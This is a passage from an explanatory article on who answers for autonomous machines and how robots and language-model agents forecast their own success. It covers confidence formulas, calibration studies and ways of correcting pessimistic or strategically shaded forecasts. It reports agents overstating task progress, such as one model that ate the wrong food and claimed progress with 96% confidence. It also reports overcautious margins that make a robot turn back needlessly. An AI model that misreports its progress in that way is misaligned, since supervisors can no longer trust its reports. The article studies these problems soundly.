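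The incentive works only for things the person can change. A master can check that the anchor is ready but can't rewrite the navigation software. Holding the master responsible for the software as well could make the ship less safe, because operators who expect more blame for doing nothing than for a failed intervention may override the machine too often. Overrides from a hurried supervisor can do more harm than good, as the example of the robot in rising water showed.

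### Making the company answer

The other reply is that the law can hold the organisation responsible for the plan it designed. Suppose a ship has a 2% chance, over its lifetime, of losing its connection and drifting aground, which would cost $50 million. A second automatic anchor costs $200,000 and would halve that chance, preventing an average loss of 1% × $50 million = $500,000, so it is worth installing.

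The company has a financial reason to install the anchor only if it would bear at least 40% of the loss (200,000/500,000). If others, such as the port or coastal towns, would bear more than 60%, the company saves money by leaving the anchor out. Punishing the master doesn't change this calculation, and the master is unlikely to have $200,000 to spend on an anchor.

In many legal systems, employers must pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, so blaming the operator doesn't necessarily spare the company the cost. Uber settled with the victim's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash. The driver received the criminal punishment but didn't bear the financial loss, so Elish's argument fits the criminal side of that case better than the civil side.

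A weakness of company responsibility is that everyone may assume someone else has checked the plan. Part 108 would address this by naming an operations supervisor. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* describes this person as responsible for overall safety, security and compliance. This matches responsibility to control better than making a pilot answer for a return flight the drone planned itself, provided the supervisor can change procedures and ground the fleet. The flight coordinator is more exposed to blame, because if a drone crashes, the coordinator will be the person who was watching and could have intervened, even if they were watching several other drones at the time.

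Good records make it easier to tell whether an operator had a chance to act. IMO's code calls for ships to keep detailed logs of remote operations and automated decisions for at least 30 days and to give them to investigators on request. Leite Neves da Luz also recommends using the code's voluntary period to test overrides under time pressure and to study failed interventions. If trained masters usually need two minutes to understand an alert and had only 20 seconds, whoever designed or approved that arrangement is at fault.

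## How does a robot forecast its own success, and how accurate is it?

A person who is responsible for a robot's plan needs to know how likely the plan is to work. Robots can estimate this by simulating the task or by comparing the current run with past ones. If a robot runs on a language model, its software can also prompt the model for a numerical estimate. In recent tests, the models' estimates were mostly too high, but they still helped to tell likely successes from likely failures.

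### Simulating the task

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence is a framework for robots that plan with an explicit model of the world. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide a robot's confidence into five factors:

- how well it has interpreted what the user wants
- how closely its model matches the world
- how good its planner is
- how likely its plan is to produce acceptable outcomes
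- how it has performed on similar tasks before

They give detailed methods only for the planner and the outcomes. To assess its planner, the robot compares its expected scores with those a slower, trusted planner would probably achieve, as Israelsen and Ahmed explain in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022). The forecast of success comes from the outcome assessment, which works as follows:

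1. The supervisor sets a standard, which is the lowest acceptable score.
2. The robot simulates its plan many times and scores each run.
3. It computes *U*, the average amount by which runs beat the standard, and *L*, the average amount by which they fall short. Runs on the other side of the standard count as zero.
4. It converts the ratio of *U* to *L* into a confidence score between −1 and 1.

The formula for the last step is

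confidence = 2/(1 + exp(−*k* log(*U*/*L*))) − 1 = (*Uᵏ* − *Lᵏ*)/(*Uᵏ* + *Lᵏ*),

where *k* sets how sharply confidence changes when *U* and *L* are nearly equal. With *k* = 1, it is simply (*U* − *L*)/(*U* + *L*).

In the inspection example, turning back scores 0, so 0 is a natural standard. Suppose the robot finishes the inspection in 80 of 100 simulated runs, for 10 points each, and gets permanently stuck in the other 20, for −20 each. Then *U* is 0.8 × 10 = 8, *L* is 0.2 × 20 = 4, and confidence is 4/12, or about 0.33. On the five-grade scale in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, this counts as "good". If only 60 runs succeed, *U* is 6, *L* is 8 and confidence is about −0.14, which counts as "fair".

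With this standard, confidence is zero when the chance of success is 67%, the break-even point, so a positive score means that continuing is better on average. But the grade "fair" covers scores from −0.25 to 0.25, which here means chances of success from about 55% to 77%. A supervisor who sees only "fair" can't tell whether the robot should continue.

The 2022 study omits the minus sign and the logarithm from the formula, apparently by mistake. With *U* and *L* as defined above, the printed version would make confidence fall as the odds improved, and the robot with an 80% chance of success would report −0.76, or "very bad".

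The score is not a probability, since an 80% chance of success became a score of 0.33. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, Israelsen and colleagues suggest ignoring the sizes of the gains and losses and using only the chance of success, *p*. Confidence is then 2*p* − 1, or 0.6 in this case, which a supervisor can easily convert back into *p*.

A robot can get a low score because its task is hard, even if it plans well. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a truck delivering doughnuts across a road network while avoiding a motorcycle gang that would steal them. The truck followed the best possible plan for its model, but the gang caught it in slightly more than half of 10,000 simulated runs, so its confidence was below zero. On a map with more escape routes, its confidence was much higher.

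The score also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. An even chance of winning or losing 1 point gives a confidence of 0, and so does an even chance of winning or losing 100, though a supervisor might accept the first gamble and refuse the second.

More simulations make the forecast more precise. If the robot's chance of success in the model is 80%, an estimate from 100 runs is typically off by about 4 percentage points, and one from 10 runs by about 13. But if the model leaves out the rubble in the corridor, even a million runs will only give a precise estimate of the chance of success without the rubble.

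### Updating the forecast during the task

A forecast made before the task starts can go out of date when a ceiling falls or a wheel begins to slip. Re-simulating the task every second would catch such changes but takes a lot of computing. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) describes a robot that re-simulates only when its observations differ enough from its predictions.

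The robot first simulates the task, reports its confidence and stores where it expects to be at each moment. During the task, it compares its actual position with the stored prediction once a second. It then calculates a "surprise index" by adding up the predicted probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. The index is near 1 for an ordinary observation and near 0 for a very unexpected one. If it falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current situation and reports a new confidence score.

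Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 4 metres along a corridor, with a standard deviation of 1 metre and a bell-shaped distribution. The index is 0.32 if the robot is actually at 3 metres and 0.046 if it is at 2 metres. With a threshold of 0.05, only the observation at 2 metres triggers a new forecast.

The researchers tested seven thresholds in a simulated drive across slippery ground towards a wall, neither of which was in the robot's original model. Higher thresholds made the forecasts more accurate but took more computing. Each comparison took about 0.003 seconds, while each new forecast took about 46 seconds, even though it used only 10 simulated runs. The researchers didn't count forecasting time towards the robot's 60-second limit for reaching its goal, but for a real robot in a flooding building, that time would count.

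The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the forecasts with those of a robot that re-simulated at every step, not with how often the robot actually succeeded. The results therefore show that the trigger saves computing but makes the forecasts somewhat less accurate by that measure. They don't show that the forecasts were well calibrated. On a real robot, the surprise index fell as intended when the robot met unexpected sandbags or a cardboard box in its path.

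Updating its forecast during a task can improve a robot's decisions. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, a simulated robot chose one of three delivery points based on how confident it was of reaching each. When craters and dust moved after the start, a robot that updated its forecast completed more deliveries than one that made a single forecast. The two did equally well when nothing moved. The robot's confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared, so a supervisor can learn from an update that a robot needs less help than expected.

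The trigger works only for quantities the designers chose to monitor. A robot that checks only its position won't detect that its battery is draining too fast until the robot slows down.

### Checking the planner's assumptions

Another approach starts from what the planner takes for granted, such as that the camera works and the wheels grip the floor. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, have designers list these assumptions and write a small program to check each one during the task. Other programs track the robot's progress. The robot then looks for past moments with similar readings and uses what happened next to correct its plan:

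expected total time = time so far + planned remaining time × *η*.

Here *η* is the time the remaining work took in those past cases, divided by the time planned for it. Suppose the inspection robot has used 8 of its 20 minutes and the remaining work is planned to take 10. It has 12 minutes left, so it will finish on time if *η* is at most 1.2. If that was true in 7 of the 10 most similar past cases, the robot forecasts a 70% chance of success.

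This method doesn't need a simulator, but it does need past runs, including some that went wrong, and designers who can identify the assumptions. Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated planner may depend on a very large number of assumptions, and that nobody can know beforehand which will matter. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that designers could instead put the effort of writing the checks into making the robot better at its task.

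### Checking the forecast itself

A robot can also learn when not to rely on its forecasts. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained a second model to judge whether assumption tracking had correctly predicted success or failure (*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, 2023). The model used four inputs: how closely the situation resembled past ones, how confident the original prediction was, how much of the expected total time had passed, and how much of the task the robot had completed.

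To measure calibration error, they grouped similar forecasts, took the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and averaged the gaps. To measure discrimination, they computed the probability that a randomly chosen success had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect forecasts.

On a real robot arm that arranged blocks on a table, the original forecasts had a calibration error of 24.4% and a discrimination of 77.4%. With the second model, calibration error fell to 2.6% and discrimination rose to 94.8%. Ordinary recalibration, which converts each stated chance into a corrected one, also greatly reduced calibration error but barely changed discrimination.

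The gain in discrimination is hard to interpret because the two models had different tasks. The original forecasts had to separate successes from failures, while the second model had to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Cao and colleagues leave open how best to combine the two into a single forecast. The second model also needed additional data, and in a simulated navigation task, giving that data to the original model produced better discrimination (98.5%) than the second model (93.9%). The only fault in the robot arm's data was a failing camera, so the results don't show whether the second model would detect a bad forecast with another cause, such as a loose gripper.

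### How well do language models forecast?

Many newer robots have no separate planner whose assumptions designers could list. Some use a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. Such a model assigns probabilities to possible actions, but a high probability means only that the action resembles its training examples. *CalVLA* (2026) notes that learning to imitate demonstrated actions doesn't explicitly teach a model whether it will succeed. Others use a general-purpose language model that can also process images, and their software can prompt it to predict how the task will turn out.

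*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models on 100 household tasks each, such as "wash your face, then eat bread". Each model controlled an agent in a simulator. At each step, it reported which task requirements it had met, whether the last action had helped, which requirements it would have met by the end, and its confidence in each answer. In about half of the 800 runs, the simulator introduced at least one fault, such as making the agent drop an object or leaving a door shut when the agent tried to open it.

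Late in a task, the models overstated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because progress becomes harder to check. At the start, "nothing done yet" is usually right, but later the model has to determine which requirements it has met and whether they still hold. One model ate an eggplant instead of the bread and reported progress with 96% confidence. In another run, the agent dropped the bread, and the model inferred from the empty hand that the agent had eaten it, although it was visible on the floor.

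Before starting, the models typically predicted almost complete success. They lowered their predictions during the task, but their estimates were generally still too high after it had ended. Some of the early optimism may be excusable because no fault had occurred yet, but that doesn't apply to the overestimates made after the task was over.

The models also kept 87.5% of their forecasts unchanged from one report to the next, and 90.9% of these unchanged forecasts predicted full success. When models did revise a forecast, its accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 to 58.7 points, depending on the model, except when the revision accompanied a false report of progress. In those cases, predicted completion rose by an average of 30.6 points, and accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

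The models' confidence was still informative. The table shows the results for forecasts made before the start. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separated its correct forecasts from its incorrect ones.

| Model | Discrimination | Calibration error | Calibration error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.2% | 35.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 73.6% | 14.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77.2% | 34.5% | 8.5% |
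| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.8% | 26.1% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.7% | 33.6% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.5% | 49.2% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.6% | 55.2% | 13.4% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 76.8% | 40.1% | 10.1% |

A supervisor who judged the models only by calibration, or how far their numbers were off, would choose Terra, which had the best calibration but the second-worst discrimination. DeepSeek had the worst calibration, but its discrimination was second-best, so its numbers are more useful than Terra's for picking out doubtful forecasts.

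For the last column, Yang and colleagues fitted a simple correction to each model's results on some of the tasks and tested it on the others. It lowered the calibration error for all eight models and every type of report. But a low calibration error can be misleading. For Gemini's reports on whether its last action had helped, the correction cut the error to 0.03% by giving almost the same confidence every time. Like the forecasts of the robot that gives 70% for every building, the corrected confidence was well calibrated but nearly useless for telling good reports from bad ones.

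Training may also improve discrimination. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded during training when its stated confidence matched the outcome. In text-based household tasks, it learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. That could help a supervisor decide which buildings to give to the robot, but not when to interrupt it in a building it can usually handle. *VLAConf* (2026) instead estimates the chance of success from a robot-control model's internal signals, without changing the model.

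### Would stronger models or real robots do better?

Yang and colleagues tested the agent only in simulation. It chose from 42 ready-made actions, such as "open door", and received a written list of the objects it could see. A real robot has to recognise objects through a noisy camera and control its own movements, so it may have more trouble judging its progress.

The test also used mainly small and mid-sized models and left out the strongest ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, so we can't tell from the results how those would do. Nominally weaker models sometimes did better, with Terra completing more tasks than Sol, and Haiku more than Sonnet.

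Evidence from other fields suggests that stronger models are also too optimistic. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine conjectures, or 10%. It was better at ranking the conjectures by how likely it was to resolve them. It resolved about 5% of those it gave a 50–59% chance and 38% of those it gave an 80–89% chance.

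AI models also tend to overestimate their success on software tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some coding agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its success on command-line tasks, by 13 to 38 points on one set, and the smaller models were further off. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested was overconfident on single-step tasks, but most could partly distinguish the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

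Part of this optimism comes from the choice of tasks. Researchers usually test models on difficult problems, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time can overestimate its chances by up to 90 percentage points but underestimate them by only 10. In *Blind Spots*, the models lowered their forecasts on a harder set of tasks, but their success rates fell by more. A robot that succeeds at routine work 98% of the time can overestimate its chances by at most 2 points, so it could well underestimate them instead.

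### Pessimism about time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested the language models Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on software and research tasks. The agents mostly overestimated how long they would need. People tend to underestimate, which is known as the planning fallacy.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found a similar error in older models. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time. Two small open models underestimated, with medians of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time. Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have learned from text how long tasks take people, but have no information about their own speed.

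GPT-5's time estimates correlated only moderately with the actual times (0.55). When Garikaparthi picked 11 pairs in which the task that seemed harder was quicker, GPT-5 identified the longer task in only two. Dividing its estimates by six would correct their average but leave many of them in the wrong order.

Neither study tested robots, but if a robot made the same error about a 10-minute inspection, it would forecast about an hour and might turn back to save its battery. This may be less of a problem for physical work, because a robot can calculate much of its travel time from distance and speed.

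Yang and colleagues also found some underconfidence. When several models, notably Haiku, Sonnet and MiMo, reported that an action had changed nothing, they were right more often than their confidence implied. This is much narrower than underestimating the chance of finishing a task.

### Where pessimistic forecasts come from

If language models are mostly too optimistic about success, a robot's consistently pessimistic forecasts probably result from choices its engineers made. Israelsen and colleagues point out that engineers in other fields routinely use safety factors and design margins to allow for uncertainty. In a robot, such a margin can make a reasonable forecast too pessimistic.

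Suppose the inspection robot succeeds in 8 of 10 simulated runs. The best estimate of its chance of success is 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. A cautious engineer might have the robot report the lower end. It would then turn back, because 49% is below the break-even chance of 67%. If it had succeeded in 80 of 100 runs, the lower end would be 71% and it would go on, even though only the number of simulated runs had changed.

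A strict standard has a similar effect on confidence scores. If the supervisor demands at least 5 points instead of 0, the robot with an 80% chance of success has *U* = 4 and *L* = 5, and its confidence falls from 0.33 to −0.11. A supervisor who doesn't know which standard the robot is using could attribute the low score to poor expected performance rather than to the strict standard.

Cautious rules, such as Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic lights, can make a robot act pessimistically even when its forecast is accurate. An observer outside the car can't tell whether it stopped because of such a rule or because it forecast trouble.

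A fixed margin also affects models differently. If nearly all of the calibration errors in Yang and colleagues' test were overestimates, subtracting 20 points from every forecast would leave Terra's forecasts about 6 points too low on average and DeepSeek's still about 35 points too high. A software update that replaced Terra with DeepSeek could therefore switch a robot from underestimating its chance of success to overestimating it, without any visible change to the robot or its margin.

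## How can a supervisor tell an honest but pessimistic forecast from an unreliable one?

A supervisor can tell them apart by grouping past missions by the robot's forecast and comparing how often each group succeeded. If success rates rise with the forecasts but are consistently higher than them, the robot is pessimistic. If success rates stay about the same whatever the robot forecast, its forecasts are unreliable. This comparison needs outcomes, but a supervisor who believes a low forecast turns the robot back and never learns whether the mission would have succeeded.

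### Two robots with the same averages

In the inspection example, suppose two robots each report 20%, 50% and 80% chances of success equally often. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. The pessimistic robot's stated odds are always a third of the true odds. The unreliable robot succeeds 70% of the time whatever it reports.

| Report | Average score if the report is accurate | Pessimistic robot: true chance | Pessimistic robot: average score | Unreliable robot: true chance | Unreliable robot: average score |
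|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −14 | 43% | −7.1 | 70% | +1 |
| 50% | −5 | 75% | +2.5 | 70% | +1 |
| 80% | +4 | 92% | +7.7 | 70% | +1 |

Both robots report 50% on average, and both succeed in about 70% of missions if the supervisor always lets them continue. Someone who compared only these averages would conclude that both were 20 points too pessimistic. But they need different treatment, as the average scores per mission show:

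| What the supervisor does | Pessimistic robot | Unreliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Takes reports at face value and continues only at 80% | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Ignores the reports and always continues | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Triples the stated odds and continues at 50% and 80% | 3.4 | 0.7 |

Tripling the reported odds is best for the pessimistic robot. The break-even chance of success is still 67%, or odds of 2, but this robot reports it as 40%, or odds of 2/3. For the unreliable robot, tripling the odds is worse than ignoring the reports, because the supervisor still turns back at a report of 20% without good reason.

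### Bias, missing information and shading

A supervisor can use arithmetic to correct a pessimistic robot's steady bias, but not to supply the information an unreliable robot lacks. A forecast can also be wrong because someone has deliberately shifted it to influence the supervisor's decision. The supervisor can correct for this shading only until that person changes the amount.

Time estimates can be close on average without showing which tasks will take longer. Garikaparthi also asked language models how long a task had taken after they had finished it. On average, the small model OLMo3-7B estimated 30 seconds for tasks that took 27. But its estimates before the tasks had no correlation with the actual times (−0.06). It overestimated easy tasks and put the hardest ones at a median of 0.39 times their real length. A supervisor would do at least as well using the average length of past jobs.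 GPT-5's estimates were about six times too long, but they give a rough idea of which jobs are long.

When correcting a robot's forecasts doesn't make them reliable, giving the robot better information can help. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken, with and without time cues in the transcript. Without the cues, the typical error grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1. A robot that can't judge whether a floor will hold may likewise need a better sensor.

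### Why an honest forecast can be too low

An honest forecast can be pessimistic because mistakes in one direction do more harm. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) builds on a 1969 result by the economist Clive Granger, who showed that the best forecast is then biased away from the more harmful mistake. Suppose each minute an inspection runs past the forecast is four times as bad as each minute it finishes early, because the battery may run out. The best single forecast is the time the robot has a 4/(4 + 1) = 80% chance of beating.

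If inspection times follow a bell curve with an average of 10 minutes, that forecast is 11.7 minutes when the standard deviation is 2 minutes and 14.2 minutes when it is 5. The padding grows with the uncertainty, so subtracting a fixed number of minutes can't be right for both kinds of building. Christoffersen and Diebold show that when uncertainty is unusually low, a forecast with a fixed margin can do worse than one with no margin.

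A forecaster who followed the 80% rule would overestimate 80% of the time. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, 83% of Sol's time forecasts were too high, compared with 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Fable. A model that misjudges its own speed could produce the same figure, so this doesn't show that Sol was being cautious. Economists have the same problem with human forecasters. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) found that standard tests are poor at distinguishing an irrational forecaster from one for whom errors in one direction are worse.

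This kind of caution suits someone who acts on the number directly, such as an operator who charges the battery for exactly the forecast time. It is a problem for a supervisor who compares a chance of success with the 67% threshold. The threshold already accounts for how bad losing the robot would be, so a forecast that also accounts for it counts the loss twice. In *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (1999), Granger himself advised forecasters to generally supply the whole predicted distribution. The supervisor can then add whatever caution the decision needs.

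Safety margins can also combine to make a forecast too pessimistic. Suppose an inspection succeeds only if the map is right, the wheels grip and the battery lasts, each of which has an independent 95% chance. The chance of success is 0.95³, or 86%. If three teams of engineers each lower one of these estimates by 10 percentage points to be safe, the robot reports 0.85³, or 61%, and turns back from a mission worth 5.7 points on average. Each team has acted reasonably and may not know about the other margins.

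A robot that plans for the worst case has a similar bias. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time on dry floors and 50% on wet ones, and 80% of floors are dry. Its true chance of success is 82%, but if it always assumes a wet floor, it reports 50%. It reports the same 50% for a building that is almost certainly dry and one that is almost certainly wet, so the supervisor can't tell from the forecast where the robot is more likely to succeed. Enough worst-case planning can therefore make a pessimistic forecast unreliable.

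The robot's engineers may also have tuned its forecasts on harder conditions than it now faces. A similar problem occurs in medicine when doctors use a risk score on a new group of patients. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* tested a score that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. In Chiayi, Taiwan, the actual odds were about twice the predicted odds, but the score still ranked patients appropriately. The researchers concluded that the score had to be recalibrated locally before doctors could use its percentages.

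A supervisor can correct any of these biases without knowing the cause, as long as the cause stays the same. Knowing the cause helps the supervisor predict when the correction will stop working. If the robot pads its forecasts in proportion to its uncertainty, the correction will be too small in unfamiliar buildings. If the robot was tuned on collapsed buildings, the correction will be too large when it enters a collapsed building.

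### The correction formula

Tripling the odds is a special case of a general formula for recalibration:

logit *p* = *a* logit *q* + *b*.

Here *q* is the chance the robot states, *p* is the corrected chance, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. In terms of odds, the formula is

corrected odds = *eᵇ* × (stated odds)*ᵃ*.

Yang and colleagues used it to correct the eight models in their household tests. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) uses it to model how people mentally adjust an AI's stated confidence.

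The logit of 50% is zero, so *a* drops out and *b* alone determines what a 50% report means. When the robot reports 50%, it succeeds half the time if *b* is zero and more often if *b* is positive. For the pessimistic robot, *b* is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, so a 50% report means a 75% chance of success.

The value of *a* determines how much weight to give to differences between reports:

- If *a* is 1, the differences are about right, and only the level may need correcting. The pessimistic robot is an example.
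- If *a* is between 0 and 1, the reports are too extreme. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, a 90% report means 75% and a 10% report means 25%.
- If *a* is above 1, the reports are too moderate. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, a 60% report means 69%.
- If *a* is 0, the reports carry no information. The unreliable robot has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.85, which gives 70% every time.
- If *a* is negative, higher reports mean lower chances, which usually points to a fault in the software or the log.

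Working with odds avoids impossible probabilities. Adding 25 percentage points to every report would also turn 50% into 75%, but it would turn 80% into 105%.

The value *a* is harder to estimate than *b*. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* tested a model on 160 pregnancies, 23 of them with diabetes. The estimate of *a* was 0.56, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 1.09, so the forecasts might have needed almost complete flattening or none at all. Once the ranking looks sound, a supervisor with a few dozen missions will usually do better to assume that *a* is 1 and estimate only *b*.

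The same study shows why checking the sign of *b* against simple averages is useful. Its estimate of *b* was −1.83, which means that the forecasts were too high, with a 50% forecast corresponding to a risk of about 14%. The paper instead interprets the estimate as underestimating the risk. Underestimates alone could not have produced the average gap of 34 points between forecast and outcome, because only 14.7% of the women had diabetes. Raising the forecasts to correct for the supposed underestimation would have made them worse.

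### Missions that never happen

A supervisor who takes the pessimistic robot at face value turns back whenever it reports a 50% chance of success, so the log has no outcomes for those forecasts. The supervisor never sees the 75% success rate that would expose the bias, and may even feel vindicated because no robot has been lost on a 50% mission.

Psychologists have studied the same trap in people. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes how people avoid an option they wrongly believe is bad, and so never get the information that would change their minds. The term "hot stove effect" for this goes back to *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001). Denrell later proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a negative bias remains even if people only choose the option less often rather than avoid it altogether.

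The trap applies to pessimistic forecasts, not optimistic ones. If a robot reports 80% when its true chance of success is 50%, the supervisor keeps sending it in, and the failures soon show that something is wrong. Bad luck can also make a supervisor underestimate a good robot. Suppose the supervisor sends the robot in when it reports 50%, but stops doing so if at least two of the first three missions fail. A robot whose true chance is 75% has a 16% chance of failing that often, and it then gets no opportunity to correct the supervisor's estimate.

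Lenders have a similar problem, because they learn whether someone repays only if they make the loan. Statisticians call such data "selective labels". *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a simple example in which every applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only one in ten. When the lender retrains its model only on the accepted applicants, the result is as far as possible from the model that complete data would produce. The retrained model also rates the other nine in ten as poor risks, and the lender has no data showing that they would have repaid.

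For the same reason, a supervisor can't safely work out what a 50% report means from missions with an 80% report. The supervisor would run those missions anyway, so no extra ones are needed to collect this evidence. After about 42 of them, a success rate of 92% would be clearly higher than the 80% the robot reported. But at least two explanations would fit that result equally well. If *a* is 1, a 50% report means a 75% chance of success, but if *a* = 1.79 and *b* = 0, it means a 50% chance.

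Valdrighi and colleagues handle missing outcomes by setting limits on what they could be and preparing for the worst case within those limits. In their lending simulation, this performed almost as well as having every outcome. The method's answer is closer to the one complete data would give when the limits are narrower and fewer outcomes are missing. A supervisor can sometimes narrow the limits with little effort. For example, if another robot or a human crew later enters a building that the first robot avoided, they can record whether the first robot's planned route was passable.

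### What a trial costs

The supervisor can test the forecasts directly by letting the robot continue on some missions despite a 50% report. Out of 16 such missions, about 8 will succeed if the report is accurate, and about 12 if the robot is pessimistic and the true success rate is 75%. If the report is accurate, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in the success rate) is √(0.5 × 0.5/16), or 12.5 percentage points, so the gap between 50% and 75% is two standard errors.

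If the report is accurate, the trial missions lose an average of 5 points each, or 80 in total. If the robot is pessimistic, the trial itself gains 40 points, and every later mission with a 50% report gains another 2.5. The supervisor would then need 32 of those later missions to gain the 80 points they had put at risk.

A 16-mission trial can give the wrong answer. If the supervisor adopts the correction after 11 or more successes, they have an 81% chance of correcting a pessimistic robot and an 11% chance of wrongly correcting an accurate one. Whether the trial is worthwhile also depends on how likely pessimism was beforehand. If the supervisor thinks both explanations are equally likely, the trial loses 20 points on average, and 27 later missions make up the loss, even allowing for wrong conclusions. If the supervisor gives pessimism only a 20% chance, they should require 12 successes,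 and the trial would need about 350 later missions to make up its loss.

If 12 of the 16 missions succeed, which is a typical result, the true chance of success could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The trial also provides no information about *a*, because every report in it was 50%.

To check whether the robot's ranking is informative, the supervisor needs to compare missions with different reports, preferably far apart. If the alternative is a flat 70% for every report, seven missions with a 20% report and seven with an 80% report would be enough to put the gap between 43% and 92% at two standard errors. Comparing 50% reports with 80% reports would take about 56 of each. However, each mission with a 20% report loses 7 points on average with the pessimistic robot, and 14 if the report is accurate.

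Supervisors can limit the losses from a trial by using an expendable robot. If it runs the same software but losing it subtracts only 5 points instead of 20, continuing at a true 50% chance of success gains 2.5 points on average, so the trial is worth running whatever the result. They should also choose missions at random from those where the robot reports 50%. If they try only buildings that look easy, the robot will succeed more often than it would across all such missions, and they will raise its forecasts too much.

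### When someone gains from a gloomy forecast

A robot that calculates its forecast from simulations has no stake in the answer, but the company that wrote its software might. If that company has to replace robots lost under warranty, for example, it would prefer supervisors to take fewer risks than they would choose for themselves, and could make the forecasts gloomier to discourage them.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of such advice. An adviser knows something that a decision-maker doesn't and sends a message. The decision-maker then chooses an action that affects both, and the message affects them only through that action. Because their interests are similar but not identical, the adviser can credibly report only a range that contains the truth, not the exact figure.

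Suppose the manufacturer's software accurately calculates what share of a building the robot should inspect, and that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The supervisor wants to inspect exactly that share, while the manufacturer wants 10 points less. For both, the harm grows with the square of the gap between the share inspected and the share they want. If the supervisor took exact reports at face value, the manufacturer would have the software subtract 10 points from each. The supervisor would learn to add 10 back, the manufacturer would subtract another 10, and so on.

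The most informative reports that remain credible are "below 70%" and "above 70%". The supervisor responds with the middle of the reported range, 35% or 85%. When the right share is exactly 70%, the manufacturer wants 60%, which is halfway between these responses, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Below 70% it prefers the lower response and above 70% the higher one, so it reports the correct range. If the two sides' preferred shares differed by only 2 points, the manufacturer could credibly report as many as five ranges. If they differed by 25 points or more, the supervisor would learn nothing from the reports.

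*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) points out that communication can break down even when both sides want the same thing. If the supervisor ignores every report, the adviser has no reason to make the reports informative, and the supervisor is right to ignore uninformative reports. Forecasts can therefore stay unreliable partly because the supervisor ignores them.

Misreporting usually has some downside for the person who does it, such as a penalty if an audit discovers it. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added such a downside to the model, with an adviser who wants to appear better than they are. The adviser almost always exaggerates, although the listener expects this and isn't fooled on average. Stopping wouldn't help the adviser, because the listener would still discount an honest report. The warranty case works the same way, except that the manufacturer understates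 the forecast. If supervisors expect forecasts to be 10 points too low, they will read an honest 60% as 70%, so the manufacturer keeps understating.

To check for deliberate exaggeration, supervisors can save the sensor recordings from a set of buildings and run new versions of the software on them after the manufacturer learns that customers are correcting its forecasts. Deliberate exaggeration tends to grow in response to the correction, but an honest bias has no reason to change. Kartik's results suggest a remedy, since exaggeration shrinks as the penalty for misreporting rises. A contract could require the manufacturer to publish its forecasts next to the outcomes and pay a penalty for large gaps.

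Asking for a ranking may also help. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh showing that an adviser can sometimes credibly report which of two values is larger, even when it couldn't credibly report either value alone. A manufacturer that wants less risk in every building gains little by swapping the order of two similar ones. But it might still rank a flooded building too low if water damage is especially expensive under the warranty.

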